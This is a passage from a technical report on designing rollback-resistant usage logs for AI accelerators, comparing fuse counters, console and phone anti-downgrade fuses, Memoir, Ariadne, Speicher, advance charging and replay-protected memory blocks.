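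While the power is on, the chip keeps a copy of its fuse map in working memory and marks extra bits in the copy without burning the corresponding fuses. The pattern of burned and marked bits is the counter value. Each time the chip saves data, it moves to a new pattern and uses that pattern in the key for the file's authentication tag, so older files fail the check. If the power fails, a small internal reserve, such as a capacitor or battery, keeps the chip running long enough to burn the current pattern into the fuses. At the next start, only the last saved file matches the fuses.

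A few fuses can represent many values, because the value depends on which bits the chip chooses as well as how many. Le Roy and colleagues give an example with 36 fuses, four of them already burned. The chip burns one more at start-up, leaving 31. In the version that uses the fewest bits, the chip marks a different single bit for each of the first 31 saves, then starts using pairs at the 32nd. There are 465 pairs and 4,495 groups of three, so the chip could save 4,991 times in one session and burn at most three fuses at the end.

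The extra bit burned at start-up is meant to protect against an owner who stops the final write. Without it, the chip would restart from the same fuses and could repeat the same patterns, which would make files from the interrupted session valid again. Burning a bit before any updatable software runs gives the new session a different starting point, but patterns can still repeat. If the interrupted session had marked bits 7 and 9 together, a new session that burns bit 7 at start-up and later marks bit 9 reaches the same pattern, and the old file matches again. A log would be safer if the chip burned its start-up bits in a separate row of fuses and included the number of bits burned there in each file's key. Files from an interrupted session would then always have too low a number.

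If the example chip used this method and restarted weekly, a single set of about 920 fuses, including the separate row, would be enough for a save every minute for five years. About 1,200 would be enough for a save every second over the same period. Burning a fuse at each save would take 2.6 million fuses for saves every minute and 158 million for saves every second.

Even with the separate row, the log depends on the reserve working. If the reserve fails, the fuses match no saved file, and the chip rejects every file, including the latest. An owner who could disable the reserve therefore couldn't restore an old log but could make the current one useless, which might be all they wanted if the chip then began a new log. The chip has to report the failure, and the verifier has to decide how many such failures to excuse as faulty parts. For devices without a reserve, Le Roy and colleagues suggest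 a sensor that triggers the write when someone opens the case. This suits a phone with a removable battery, but a data-centre owner can cut the power without touching the machine.

The mechanism in the patent's main claim would be harmful for a log. If the chip detects unauthorised firmware, it deliberately burns extra fuses, which changes the counter and makes the stored data permanently unreadable. This protects a phone user's secrets from a thief, but an owner who wanted to get rid of a log could trigger it by trying to install unauthorised firmware.

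### How many fuses chips have

Manufacturers usually provide enough fuses for a few hundred firmware versions and have little reason to provide more. Caliptra has 128 bits for the version of its main firmware. It also leaves chip makers two areas for their own purposes, one of 520 bits for secrets and one of 984 bits. Microchip's *Holding Registers* describes a security design with a 255-bit counter for firmware versions.

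Caliptra also uses fuses to protect a record similar to a log. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, it stores a record of who owns the chip in external flash and authenticates it with a key derived from a fixed secret and the current value of a fuse array. Each change of state burns one bit, which changes the key, so the old record no longer passes the check. The same method could protect a sealed log file. The recommended array has 256 bits, four too few to burn one for each of the example chip's 260 restarts.

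A range of Silicon Labs microcontrollers that use external flash has by far the largest counter among these designs. Silicon Labs' *SE Anti-Rollback OTP Bit Consumption* explains that the chip burns one bit each time it updates a protected region holding its security settings. Upgrading the firmware of the chip's security processor burns three bits. The counter has at least 16,000 bits and can expand into free space nearby. A sample readout shows 9 bits used and 65,526 remaining. Silicon Labs still warns developers that repeatedly reprogramming a chip can use up the counter.

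The table shows how long each of these arrays would last if the example chip used all of it as a log counter, with one copy of each bit.

| Fuse array | Bits | One count a week | One count a day | One count an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, life-cycle transitions | 24 | 24 weeks | 24 days | 1 day |
| CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra firmware version | 128 | 2.5 years | 4 months | 5 days |
| Microchip, firmware version | 255 | 4.9 years | 8 months | 11 days |
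| CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra space for chip makers | 984 | 19 years | 2.7 years | 41 days |
| Petrie, antifuses in one security block | 2,000 | 38 years | 5.5 years | 83 days |
| Silicon Labs, sample readout | 65,535 | Over 1,000 years | 179 years | 7.5 years |

Storing three copies of each bit cuts these times to a third. Caliptra's 984 bits would give 328 counts, still enough for 260 weekly restarts. Petrie's 2,000 antifuses would no longer last five years at one count a day, and the Silicon Labs counter would last two and a half years at one count an hour. At one count a minute, the Silicon Labs counter would run out in a month and a half even with only one copy of each bit.

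### Fuses for the example chip

A company designing a new accelerator could add more fuses, up to the limit set by chip area. Suppose each eFuse, with its share of the surrounding circuits, takes 10 square micrometres. This is a round number, and the real one depends on the manufacturing process. With three copies of each bit, daily saves would need 5,475 fuses and about 0.05 square millimetres. Hourly saves would need 131,400 fuses and 1.3 square millimetres, which is under 0.2% of an 800-square-millimetre die. That would be a very large array compared with existing fuse memories, but not an unreasonable one. Saving every minute would take 7.9 million fuses and a tenth of the die, and saving every second would need about six times the die's entire area.

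A fuse counter could protect an hourly log on a new accelerator. It could perhaps protect a weekly log on an existing chip, if the chip has a few hundred spare fuse bits and its firmware can burn them. Weekly saves would also need either a power reserve or a rule that counts use in advance. Otherwise, an owner could erase the record of six days of use by cutting the power.

Fuses are also poorly suited to storing the log head. Unlike MRAM, a fuse memory would need 256 fresh bits for every new log head, plus one to mark the write as complete. A single copy would need 66,820 bits for 260 restarts, slightly more than the Silicon Labs counter has. A fuse design will generally have to store a count instead, which has the crash problems of any bare counter.

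The designers also have to decide what the chip does once every fuse bit is used. Caliptra keeps enforcing the highest version number it can store, which is reasonable for firmware because the chip still rejects everything older. If a log counter stopped at its maximum, every new file would carry the same number and the owner could restore any of them, so the log chip has to stop signing instead. Silicon Labs' microcontrollers follow a similar rule and refuse any operation that would need another bit, including firmware updates.

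That rule lets anyone who can restart the machine ruin the accelerator. At two minutes per restart, 328 counts would last about 11 hours. A crash loop could also use up an honest owner's counts overnight. Burning a bit only when there is new work to record would prevent the accidental case, though malicious software could still force a burn by running a tiny job after each restart.

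## Anti-downgrade fuses in game consoles and phones

Fuse counters for AI licences and logs exist only as proposals, but makers of game consoles and phones have been burning fuses in their customers' devices since the 2000s to stop owners from going back to older system software. Older versions often have security flaws that let owners run programs the manufacturer hasn't approved. Consoles and phones are therefore the largest test so far of fuse counters against owners who physically possess the device. Owners got around the counter on both consoles described here, but none of the console or phone cases shows a burnt fuse returning to its original state.

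### How a fuse blocks old software

An old software release poses the same problem as last week's log file. The manufacturer signed it, and the signature stays valid even after the manufacturer finds a flaw and publishes a fix. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, part of the manual for its Jetson line of small computers, describes the usual solution. Each release carries a version number, and the chip stores a second number in fuses. When the device starts, the loader, which checks other software before starting it, compares the two numbers.

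Suppose the device has burnt five fuses. The loader refuses release 4 and starts release 5. If it finds release 6, it starts it and burns a sixth fuse, and from then on release 5 won't run. Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting* explains that the version number is in a signed header, so the loader can read it without running the release. According to Nvidia's *Ratchet Constraints*, the device resets or fails to start after a refusal, and a recovery procedure begins.

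The owner can't unburn a fuse, but the protection also depends on the fuse burning when the software orders it and on the comparison running before any code the owner has chosen.

### Xbox 360

The main processor in Microsoft's Xbox 360, a console from 2005, has 768 fuse bits. The console burns fuses when it updates its kernel, the core of the operating system, and afterwards it won't run kernels older than the fuses allow. According to lecture slides from the University of Arizona, the fuses are mainly meant to prevent downgrades. Only some fuses can count updates, because others hold the processor's own key, as Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets* explains.

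In August 2007, Engadget's *eFuse blown, 360 homebrew now possible* reported that hobbyists had downgraded to a vulnerable kernel despite the fuses. They used a timing attack, which works out a secret from how long a computation takes. The attack broke the assumption that the start-up checks would accept an old kernel only if the fuses allowed it.

Engadget's article does not show that the group restored a burnt fuse, though its loose wording could suggest that they reset one. The article describes the group as having "flashed" a fuse, and the headline calls it blown. Blowing another fuse would raise a counter, not lower it.

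The design's second weak point was that the voltage for burning a fuse comes, according to Free60, from the circuit board, which the owner could reach. Microsoft therefore had to assume that the fuse would burn. Petrie warns of the same weakness in antifuses that depend on an outside voltage source.

### Nintendo Switch

The Nintendo Switch, released in March 2017, uses an Nvidia chip and has the best-documented counter of the four cases. Nintendo Switch Brew's *Fuses*, a page by hobbyists who study the console, lists how many burnt fuses each system version expects. The first version expects one, and versions 17.0.0 to 18.1.0, the latest listed as of June 2024, expect 19. GitHub's *FuseCheck*, the page of a program that reads the counter, gives 22 for version 21.0.0. The counter can reach 32, according to HackerNoon's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its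 own fuses*.

The console burns the fuses when it first starts the new version, not when it downloads it. If the loader finds too few burnt fuses, it enables fuse writing, burns the missing ones, disables writing again and forces a reset. After the reset it counts again, and it halts if the number still doesn't match. The loader therefore detects any failed burn, as long as Nintendo's loader is in control. The console also writes the same count to two places, each with a redundant copy. Nintendo has thus shown that a mass-market product can check each burn before relying on it.

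The loader halts if it finds more burnt fuses than its version allows, which prevents a downgrade. Each version's loader contains its own expected number, so when an owner installs an old version, the old loader performs the check. This works only because Nintendo included the check from the first version onwards. Nvidia's Jetson design is safer in this respect, because software already on the device reads the old release's version number before that release runs.

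Nintendo doesn't raise the expected number of burnt fuses with every update. The fuses don't stop an owner from going from version 18.1.0 back to 17.0.0, for example, because the expected number is 19 for both. On development consoles it is at most one, presumably so that programmers can switch between versions.

In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the Switch's boot ROM, the permanent code that runs before the loader. Nintendo couldn't fix it with an update, and HackerNoon put the number of affected consoles at about 15 million. The downgrade protection worked only if the console ran the code that compared the fuse count. The flaw let an owner start other code first, so the burnt fuses no longer limited what the console could run. Nintendo Switch Brew reports that the factory burned a correction into a different set of fuses on later consoles.

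The boot ROM matters more than the fuse array on a log chip, because an owner who controls the first code to run can ignore even a flawless rollback counter and probably has access to the signing key as well. The chip maker can't fix a flaw in that code on accelerators it has already sold.

### Samsung's Knox fuses

Samsung uses fuses on its phones to block old software and keep a permanent record of tampering. Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security*, updated in March 2025, describes rollback prevention fuses that encode the oldest bootloader version the phone will run. Samsung sets this minimum when it first installs the system software and raises it with certain later updates. Samsung doesn't say how many of these fuses there are.

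Samsung phones record tampering in a single fuse called the Knox Warranty Bit. The phone burns this fuse when it detects an unapproved state, for example if the owner loads a kernel without a valid signature or turns off a critical security feature. According to an older Samsung technical note, the company can configure a phone to respond to a failed signature check by either burning the fuse or halting startup. The owner can keep using the phone after the fuse is burnt, but the record of tampering is permanent.

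The phone uses the fuse's value when it decrypts keys tied to the device, so once the value changes, those keys and all the data they protect are lost. Samsung Pay and work profiles stop working, and a factory reset does not restore them. The phone can also send outside services a statement of its condition, signed with a key that only it has.

The Warranty Bit is the closest thing in these devices to a usage log, with room for one entry recording that something unapproved once ran. The owner can't delete this entry by restoring the phone's storage, and Samsung says it is permanent whatever the owner does later. A verifier could send an accelerator a nonce and request the same kind of statement. But the fuse records only what Samsung's start-up and monitoring code detects, so relying on it means assuming that this code runs.

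An AI chip shouldn't copy this loss of data, because it would give an owner a way to get rid of the log, as would the deliberate fuse burning in Qualcomm's patent.

### Pixel and Qualcomm-based phones

Android calls the same protection anti-rollback. Google first enforced it on the Pixel 6 series, which could not return to Android 12 after an update, according to the news site Android Authority. Google raised the minimum bootloader version again in May 2025 for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series, and in May 2026 for the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold. 9to5Google's *Pixel 10's May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) explains that blocking the older bootloader also blocks the Android versions that came with it. Google doesn't state in its notices how many steps the counter has.

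Many other Android phones use Qualcomm processors. *Secure Boot and Image Authentication* (Kannisto, 2024) describes Qualcomm's rule that a device rejects a software image if it has ever successfully booted one with a higher anti-rollback number. A new number counts only after a successful boot, so a faulty update doesn't lock the owner out. The rule applies only if the phone maker has switched it on. Qualcomm's *Set the QFPROM fuses*, which covers its processors for industrial devices, lists four fuse bits that do this, including one for boot software and one for trusted apps.

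OnePlus added anti-rollback protection to its 13, 13T and 15 phones in January 2026. 9to5Google reproduced a warning that installing any earlier system version, or any unofficial one made before the update, would leave the phone permanently unable to start. The repair tools that owners had relied on would no longer work. Android Authority wrote that the only fix would be a new motherboard.

A week later OnePlus responded, in Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next regular update. OnePlus doesn't need to restore a fuse to do this, because the fuses block a version number, not the program behind it. Since OnePlus holds the signing key, it can give an old release a new number and sign it again. Whoever holds the signing key for a log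 chip's firmware could do the same, and could also sign new firmware that ignores the counter. The verifier therefore has to trust that party, or at least check which firmware the chip is running.

### Counters that nobody raised

A counter also gives no protection if the manufacturer doesn't use it. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) studied trusted apps, small programs that handle fingerprints, payments and encryption keys on Android phones. They run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the phone's software can't read. Most such environments keep the version counters for trusted apps in protected storage rather than fuses, but the check when an app loads is the same.

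Busch and colleagues collected 1,330 system releases for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65% of the Android market. The releases contained 35,541 trusted apps, counting an app once for each release it appeared in. Samsung had raised an app's version counter in 190 of these cases, and the other manufacturers had never raised one. One of the four environments in the study, used on some Xiaomi and Transsion phones, had an app format with no field for a version counter.

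The researchers then looked for apps with any of 37 known flaws and found 2,582. A raised counter blocked 22 of these. The rest were not blocked because no one had raised their counters. On 29 of the 51 models, an attacker could still load at least one flawed app after installing every update. Busch and colleagues used such apps to break into two widely used environments on fully updated phones.

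Manufacturers have one good reason not to raise a counter, since attackers can use the change to find flaws. Samsung raised the counter for a video-protection app on its A10 phone after fixing a critical flaw, but not on the S10, A40 or S20, whose versions shared the same code. Anyone comparing the releases could have guessed that those three phones were open to attack. When Samsung did raise a counter on phones with its own newer environment, it did so an average of 245 days after publishing the flaw. On the S21 and S22, it switched to raising counters regularly, even when there was no flaw to hide.

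A log counter has to rise on a schedule anyway, so it wouldn't reveal anything of this kind. It also wouldn't depend on the manufacturer remembering to raise it, because the chip does so automatically at every save.

### What honest owners lost

According to Google's instructions for the May 2025 and May 2026 updates, an owner can leave a Pixel unable to start without trying to downgrade it. A Pixel keeps two copies of its system software in separate areas of storage, called slots, and an update replaces only one of them. After the phone has started successfully from the updated slot, the other slot still holds the older bootloader. If the owner then installs a faulty build in the updated slot, the phone falls back to the other one, but can't start because that bootloader is below the minimum version. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* advises owners who install builds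 by hand to install the full update a second time, so that both slots hold an acceptable copy.

Burning the fuse only after a successful start doesn't prevent this, because the burn makes the spare copy useless. In a Qualcomm patent application by Karaginides, Guo and colleagues, the phone monitors the new software while it runs and goes back to the old version if anything is wrong. The phone retires the old version and burns the fuses only after the new software has passed. This protects against a bad update, but it too leaves the phone without an older version to fall back on.

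A log chip would have the same problem at every save. Before raising the counter, it should write the new sealed file in two places and read both back. This precaution matters more than it does on a phone, because nobody can replace a sealed log file lost from the owner's drive the way Google can replace a copy of Android.

Fuses also harm some people who modify their phones without wanting to break their security. Unofficial Android versions can keep a phone useful after the manufacturer stops updating it, and developers go back to older versions for testing. Pixel users complained to Android Authority about phones getting stuck in deep recovery states. Samsung owners who install another operating system permanently lose the payment service, even if they later restore the original system.

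The dispute over OnePlus was mostly about consent. Customers had bought the phones without the restriction, which arrived in an ordinary software update, and OnePlus explained it only after owners reported dead phones. Google, by contrast, put a warning next to the files. In Android Authority's *I've been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026), a columnist who had long recommended the brand to tinkerers called the update a breaking point. The buyer of an AI accelerator with a log counter should know before paying that the chip burns fuses, how many it has and what happens when they run out. Adding the counter later through a firmware update, as Petrie's licensing design would, is likely to anger customers in the same way, and they would have far more money at stake.

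### How much of this applies to an AI log

Two decades of consoles and phones are good evidence that burnt fuses stay burnt in ordinary owners' hands. HackerNoon described replacing a Switch's fuses by altering the chip as theoretically possible but too invasive and expensive to be a real option. But the Switch cost about $300. An AI accelerator can cost a hundred times as much, and its owner might be a government with a laboratory. Altering one chip could then be worth the money, even if, as Ansari argues, altering thousands would not be.

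Attackers also had little reason to attack the fuses themselves, because on the Xbox 360 and the Switch it was easier to bypass the code that read them, and a method that worked could be repeated on many consoles. The lack of a restored fuse is therefore weaker evidence that fuses would withstand a well-funded attacker on a chip whose start-up code has no known flaw.

Replacing the part that holds the fuses is easier than repairing them. A new OnePlus motherboard comes with a new processor and unburnt fuses, so the phone works again. Replacing an AI chip wouldn't help its owner in the same way, because the new chip has a different key. The verifier would see a new chip with an empty log and would want to know what happened to the old one.

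Version counters are also easier to manage than log counters. A version number is public and the same for every phone of a model, so a manufacturer can tell what the count should be. An accelerator's count depends on how often that chip has saved its log, which an outsider can't predict. A log counter also has to advance whether or not the owner cooperates, while a console's counter advances only when the owner accepts an update, so an owner can prevent that by keeping the console offline.

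Consoles and phones also need very few counts. The Switch's counter rose 18 times between March 2017 and June 2024, about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, its 32 places would last about 13 years. The example accelerator, which uses one count per weekly restart, would use up 32 places in just over seven months.

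## Ariadne and other ways to spend fewer counter increments

Unlike a console's version counter, a log counter must increase with every save, and most memories that could hold one allow only a limited number of saves or take too long to write. Programs in trusted execution environments have the same problem, and since 2011 researchers have found ways to reduce the resources each update uses or the number of updates needed. Any such design must also withstand a power cut during a save.

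### One save in both orders

Suppose the counter is at 11 and the drive holds the matching sealed file, S₁₁. To save more work, the chip has to write a file numbered 12 and raise the counter to 12.

If the chip raises the counter first, a crash before the new file reaches the drive locks out even an honest owner, because S₁₁ now looks like a rollback. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for cars and connected devices in which a program stores a counter value in its sealed state and treats any mismatch at recovery as a rollback attempt. If the program raises the counter before saving its state, a crash between the two steps causes the same mismatch.

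If the chip writes the file before raising the counter and keeps S₁₁ beside it, it can resume from S₁₁ after a crash between the two steps, but the leftover file numbered 12 stays on the drive. Once the chip has done different work and saved a second file numbered 12, the owner can restore either file. The owner can time the crash without much difficulty, because they control the drive and the chip has to wait for the drive to confirm the file before raising the counter.

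### Memoir's summary of past requests

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) replaces the counter with a single hash covering every request a program has received. It protects small programs that run isolated from the rest of the machine, such as a password checker. After the nth request, the program's protected memory holds hₙ, the latest value of a hash chain built like the accelerator's log, with requests in place of log entries.

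Before each request, the ordinary software saves the request and the latest sealed state to disk. The protected program checks that the state is current, updates the hash in protected memory, and only then carries out the request. If the machine crashes before the new state reaches the disk, the disk still holds the previous state and the request. At recovery, the program combines the hash in the previous state with that request. A different request would give a different hash, so if the result equals hₙ, the program had already accepted this request and can safely carry it out again.

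Memoir requires programs to be deterministic, so replaying the request on the same state always gives the same answer and reveals nothing new. A program that needs random numbers takes them from a generator whose seed is part of the sealed state.

The program has to update the hash before it starts the request. Parno and colleagues give the example of a password checker that takes longer when the guess is wrong. An attacker could wait long enough to learn that a guess had failed, then crash the machine before the program recorded the attempt. An accelerator that logs a job only after the job finishes has the same weakness, since the owner can look at the results and then decide whether to let the chip record the job.

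After a crash, an accelerator using this method would have to repeat only the step that adds an entry to the log, not the whole job. The chip would write the entry to the drive and then update the log head in its on-die memory. After a crash, it would check that the old head and the entry together give the new head. It also wouldn't need to seal its full state each time it adds an entry. For programs that stay in memory between requests, Parno and colleagues suggest saving a full copy after, say, every 100th request and replaying the later ones from the disk.

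One protected hash can also serve many programs. In an extension of Memoir, a managing program keeps a count for every other program in its own sealed state, so protecting that state protects them all. A root of trust could protect the log, the licence records and the chip's settings the same way, with a single piece of trusted memory.

Every request rewrites the protected memory, which wears the memory out and slows the request. Memoir used the memory in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised security chip, which is expected to last about 100,000 writes. One write a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. In tests with a program that did nothing, rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, 33 of them for the write to protected memory and most of the rest for saving the request to disk.

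### Writing only at shutdown

A second version, Memoir-Opt, writes to the protected nonvolatile memory only twice per start. While the machine is running, it keeps the changing part of the summary in a TPM register that resets to zero at each restart. If mains power fails, an uninterruptible power supply alerts the machine, and a small routine updates the nonvolatile memory with the register's value. Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years at this rate. The example accelerator, with 260 restarts in five years, would need 520 writes.

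An attacker could disconnect the backup supply so that the routine never runs. The nonvolatile memory would then still hold the summary from the start of the session. To prevent a rollback to that point, Memoir-Opt sets a "guard bit" in nonvolatile memory at the first update of each session, and the shutdown routine clears it. If the bit is set and the register is empty, the last session ended without a proper save, and the program refuses to continue. An attacker might also try to refill the register by replaying old requests, so each update includes a secret available only to the program.

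The guard bit stops the rollback, but it also permanently locks out an honest owner whose backup supply really fails. Machine-checked proofs show that both versions of Memoir are safe against rollback, but they don't show that the program can always resume.

The capacitor that O'Gara and colleagues propose for AI chips does the same job on a smaller scale. Parno and colleagues had suggested nearly the same improvement for the TPM, a small cache with a capacitor to save its contents to nonvolatile memory. Even with hourly backups, an owner who can disable the capacitor can erase the record of up to an hour of use at every power cut, unless the chip has something like a guard bit to show that the last save failed.

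The *ICE* scheme (Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens, 2014) doesn't need to write to secure nonvolatile memory at every update. It is also passive, and an attacker can't break state continuity by cutting the main power or any backup supply (Strackx, 2014, *Security Primitives for Protected-Module Architectures*). The prototype saved state almost five times as fast as writing to TPM memory, and Strackx expected dedicated hardware to make it about a hundred times as fast. ICE relies on a simple hardware component, so it suits a new accelerator better than one already in a data centre.

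### Ariadne and the one-bit limit

Strackx and Piessens, in *Ariadne* (2016), reduced the change in nonvolatile memory to a single bit per save. They require three guarantees:

1. An attacker can't pass off an old state as the latest one.
2. Once a program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances.
3. A sudden loss of power never leaves the system unable to resume.

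Raising the counter before writing the file breaks the third guarantee. Writing the file first breaks the second guarantee, because the owner can get the chip to accept one input and later swap in a file based on another.

With a bare counter, a chip can close this gap by advancing the counter twice at every start. Suppose it restarts at 11 and loads S₁₁. It seals the same state again as number 12 and raises the counter to 12, then does the same with number 13 before beginning work. Any leftover file numbered 12 is now too old. No earlier session can have left a file numbered 13, because the chip only writes the number after the current count, and no earlier session ran with the counter at 12. The chip always writes the file before raising the counter, so an honest owner always has a file that matches the counter. For the example chip, this adds 520 counts over five years, which is trivial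 for rewritable memory but twice as many as weekly saves alone would use.

Every scheme must change at least one bit of nonvolatile memory per save. If a save leaves that memory unchanged, the chip cannot tell at the next start which of the two files is newer. An ordinary binary counter often changes more than one bit. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) changes all four, and if the power fails partway, the counter may be left at almost any value, including a lower one.

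A Gray code is an ordering of binary patterns in which each differs from the next by one bit. An interrupted write can then leave only the old value or the new one, as long as the cell itself isn't left half-written. In the standard Gray code, though, one bit makes half of all the changes, so its cell wears out long before the others. A balanced Gray code spreads the changes as evenly as possible. Here is one for four bits:

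0000, 1000, 1100, 1101, 1111, 1110, 1010, 0010, 0110, 0100, 0101, 0111, 0011, 1011, 1001, 0001

One more change, to the last bit, leads back to 0000. The table shows how often each bit changes in a full cycle of 16 steps.

| Four-bit counter | First bit | Second bit | Third bit | Fourth bit | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| Standard Gray code | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
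| Balanced Gray code | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A log counter needs enough bits that it never wraps around to zero, because that would make an old file valid again. Hourly saves for five years take 43,800 updates, which fit in 16 bits. Suppose each cell survived only 10,000 changes. In an ordinary binary counter, the last cell would change every hour and wear out after about 14 months. In a standard Gray code, it would last a little over two years. If the changes were spread evenly across all 16 cells, each cell would change about 2,700 times in five years.

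How useful this is depends on the memory. Embedded MRAM that survives 10¹² writes doesn't need it. The experimental 4 nm RRAM might need it if its endurance turns out to be low. Flash benefits less because it normally erases cells a block at a time, so returning one bit to its erased value also erases its neighbours.

A four-fuse counter could follow the sequence above for four updates, from 0000 to 1111, but it couldn't move to the next pattern, 1110, because a blown fuse can't return to 0. Unary counting also gets four updates from four fuses, so the only way to make a fuse counter last longer is to update it less often.

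### Entries waiting for the counter

A log is easy to save in batches because each log head covers every entry before it. A single counter increment can therefore protect an hour's worth of entries. But entries added since the last increment are not protected from a rollback until the chip raises the counter again.

*SPEICHER* (Bailleu, Thalheim and colleagues, 2019) describes a database built around this kind of delay. The database runs in Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment on Intel processors, whose hardware counter took about 250 milliseconds per increment in the paper's measurements. Many databases already delay writing new data to permanent storage, so Speicher lets the trusted counter lag behind too. It handles 70,000 counter updates a second, or about 17,500 in the time the hardware counter takes to make one increment.

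When Speicher stores a record, it sends the client the record's counter value, the latest "stable" value, and the time when the new value should become stable. Nobody can roll back a stable value without detection. The client keeps its own copy of the record until the record's value is stable. If the machine crashes before then, Speicher restarts and ignores any record whose counter value is above the stable value. The client detects the restart because the database has to authenticate itself again, and it can then resend the missing data.

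Speicher works because the client wants its data to survive. An accelerator's owner is in the client's position but may want the latest log entries to disappear. If the counter increments hourly and the chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, each power cut could erase the record of up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The accelerator could withhold its results until the counter caught up, so that the owner gained nothing from unrecorded work. But accelerators in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results, and withholding those for an hour would stop the run. If the chip can reach a remote verifier, the verifier could keep copies of the latest entries instead.

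### Counting only restarts

The largest possible batch is a whole session. The chip increments the counter once at each start and writes the session number into every log entry. This uses 260 increments in five years.

If the owner runs a hidden job in session 11 and then restores the file from the end of session 10, the counter still advances to 12 at the next start. The log then skips from session 10 to session 12, so the verifier can see that a session is missing.

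But suppose the chip saves its file on Wednesday and the hidden job runs from Thursday to Sunday. The owner cuts the power and puts back Wednesday's file. At the next start, the counter reads 12 and the log contains a session 11 that ended on Wednesday. No session number is missing, so the owner can claim that the power failed on Wednesday and the machine stayed off until Monday. A restart counter alone can detect a missing session but not the missing end of one. The owner could even restore the first file of session 11, so that the session seems to have ended as soon as it began.

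The chip could add a closing entry to the log at each normal shutdown. An owner who removed the end of a session would also remove its closing entry, so the session would look like a crash. The verifier could count the apparent crashes and ask about them, but couldn't tell how much work each one might hide. To limit that amount, each counter increment has to cover a fixed quantity of work.

### Charging in advance

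O'Gara and colleagues sketch a design for a chip without a capacitor, in which the chip rounds its stored total up at each start. Suppose the chip saves its total after every 100 units of work and loses power at 173. The memory holds 100, and at the next start the chip changes it to 200. Rounding up may overcount the chip's work, but it doesn't miss any.

The chip can get the same result by recording a block of operations as used before running any of them. Petrie's licences work this way, with a regulator issuing each block, but the root of trust can also do it alone by raising the counter before it allows each block. As with a licence, a power cut erases whatever is left of the block.

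The order of saving no longer causes problems for the total, because the counter itself is the record. Multiplying it by the block size gives an upper limit on the chip's use, with no file to restore. If the power fails just after an increment, an honest owner loses a block and can carry on.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a one-day block is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Five years of continuous work takes 1,825 blocks, or about 1.58 × 10²³ operations. If each of the 260 restarts comes at a random point in a block, it wastes half a block on average, for a total of 130 blocks, or 1.12 × 10²² operations. The counter ends at 1,955, about 7% above the chip's actual use. An owner with a fixed budget of 1,825 blocks would get only 1,695 days of work from the chip.

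Shorter blocks waste less but use more counts.

| Block length | Counts for five years of work | Average use charged but not done | Most that 260 restarts could waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 391 | 910 days | 1,820 days |
| One day | 1,955 | 130 days | 260 days |
| One hour | 43,930 | 5.4 days | 10.8 days |
| One minute | 2,628,130 | 2.2 hours | 4.3 hours |

Weekly blocks are too wasteful for a chip that restarts every week, but the owner loses almost nothing with hourly blocks. Few existing fuse arrays could supply enough increments even for daily blocks.

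Charging in advance protects the total but not the description of the work, which is still in a file on the drive. An owner could run a forbidden job during one block and then restore a copy of the file saved before that block. The counter might then show 12 blocks, for example, while the log would have entries for only 11. The owner could blame the gap on a power cut at the start of the missing block.

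The verifier can limit this excuse by looking at many restarts together. If power cuts happen at random times, 260 of them should waste about 130 blocks, and almost never more than 145. An owner who claimed to have wasted 200 would need another explanation. But an owner who timed every restart for the end of a block would waste almost nothing, and could pass off up to about 130 blocks of work as the expected waste. That is 1.1 × 10²² operations per chip over five years with one-day blocks, or 4.7 × 10²⁰ with one-hour blocks.

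On a chip with rewritable on-die memory, a capacitor could reduce the waste. The chip would first count the full block as used, then use the capacitor's energy at power-off to record how much of the block was left, and subtract that amount from the total at the next start. If the owner disabled the capacitor, the unused part of the block would stay counted as used, whereas in the design that only saves the total at power-off, disabling it lets the owner erase usage.

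## Replay-protected memory blocks in flash storage

If the accelerator die has no rewritable memory and too few fuses, the chip can use a counter in a nearby storage device. Many flash devices reserve a small area called a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), which accepts only authenticated writes and counts them. RPMBs are used mainly in phones and tablets. The protocol works much like the authenticated link to a second die in the package, but the storage device is on the circuit board or in a drive bay, where the owner can reach it more easily.

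### One write and one refused replay

The root of trust and the storage device share a 256-bit secret key. The manufacturer writes the key into the device once, and the protocol has no command to change it or read it out. The device also has a 32-bit write counter that rises by one with each successful write. Nobody can reset it, as Prado explains in *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC*.

eMMC is a type of flash storage for phones and small computers. Its RPMB messages are 512 bytes long. A software library documented on pkg.go.dev lists the fields from the eMMC standard: 256 bytes of data, a 32-byte authentication tag, a 16-byte nonce, the 4-byte counter, and short fields for the address, block count, message type and result. The other 196 bytes are padding.

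Suppose the write counter is at 11 and the accelerator wants to store the log head for week 11.

1. The root of trust requests the counter value and sends a nonce. The device returns 11, with a tag that covers the nonce.
2. The root of trust puts the log head in the data field and 11 in the counter field. It computes a tag over the message with the shared key and sends everything to the device.
3. The device recomputes the tag and compares the number in the message with its own counter. Both match, so it stores the log head, raises the counter to 12 and returns a confirmation with a tag.

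To restore the week-10 log head, the owner sends the device a recording of the week-10 write. The tag is genuine, but the message carries the number 10 and the counter is at 12, so the device refuses it. If the owner changes the 10 to 12, the tag no longer matches. KIOXIA's *Introducing Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) within the e-MMC and UFS Specifications* (2022) uses a digital-wallet payment as its example of a message an attacker might record and replay.

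A replayed read response also fails because it contains an old nonce. The root of trust sends a fresh nonce with each read, and the device returns the data with a tag that covers that nonce.

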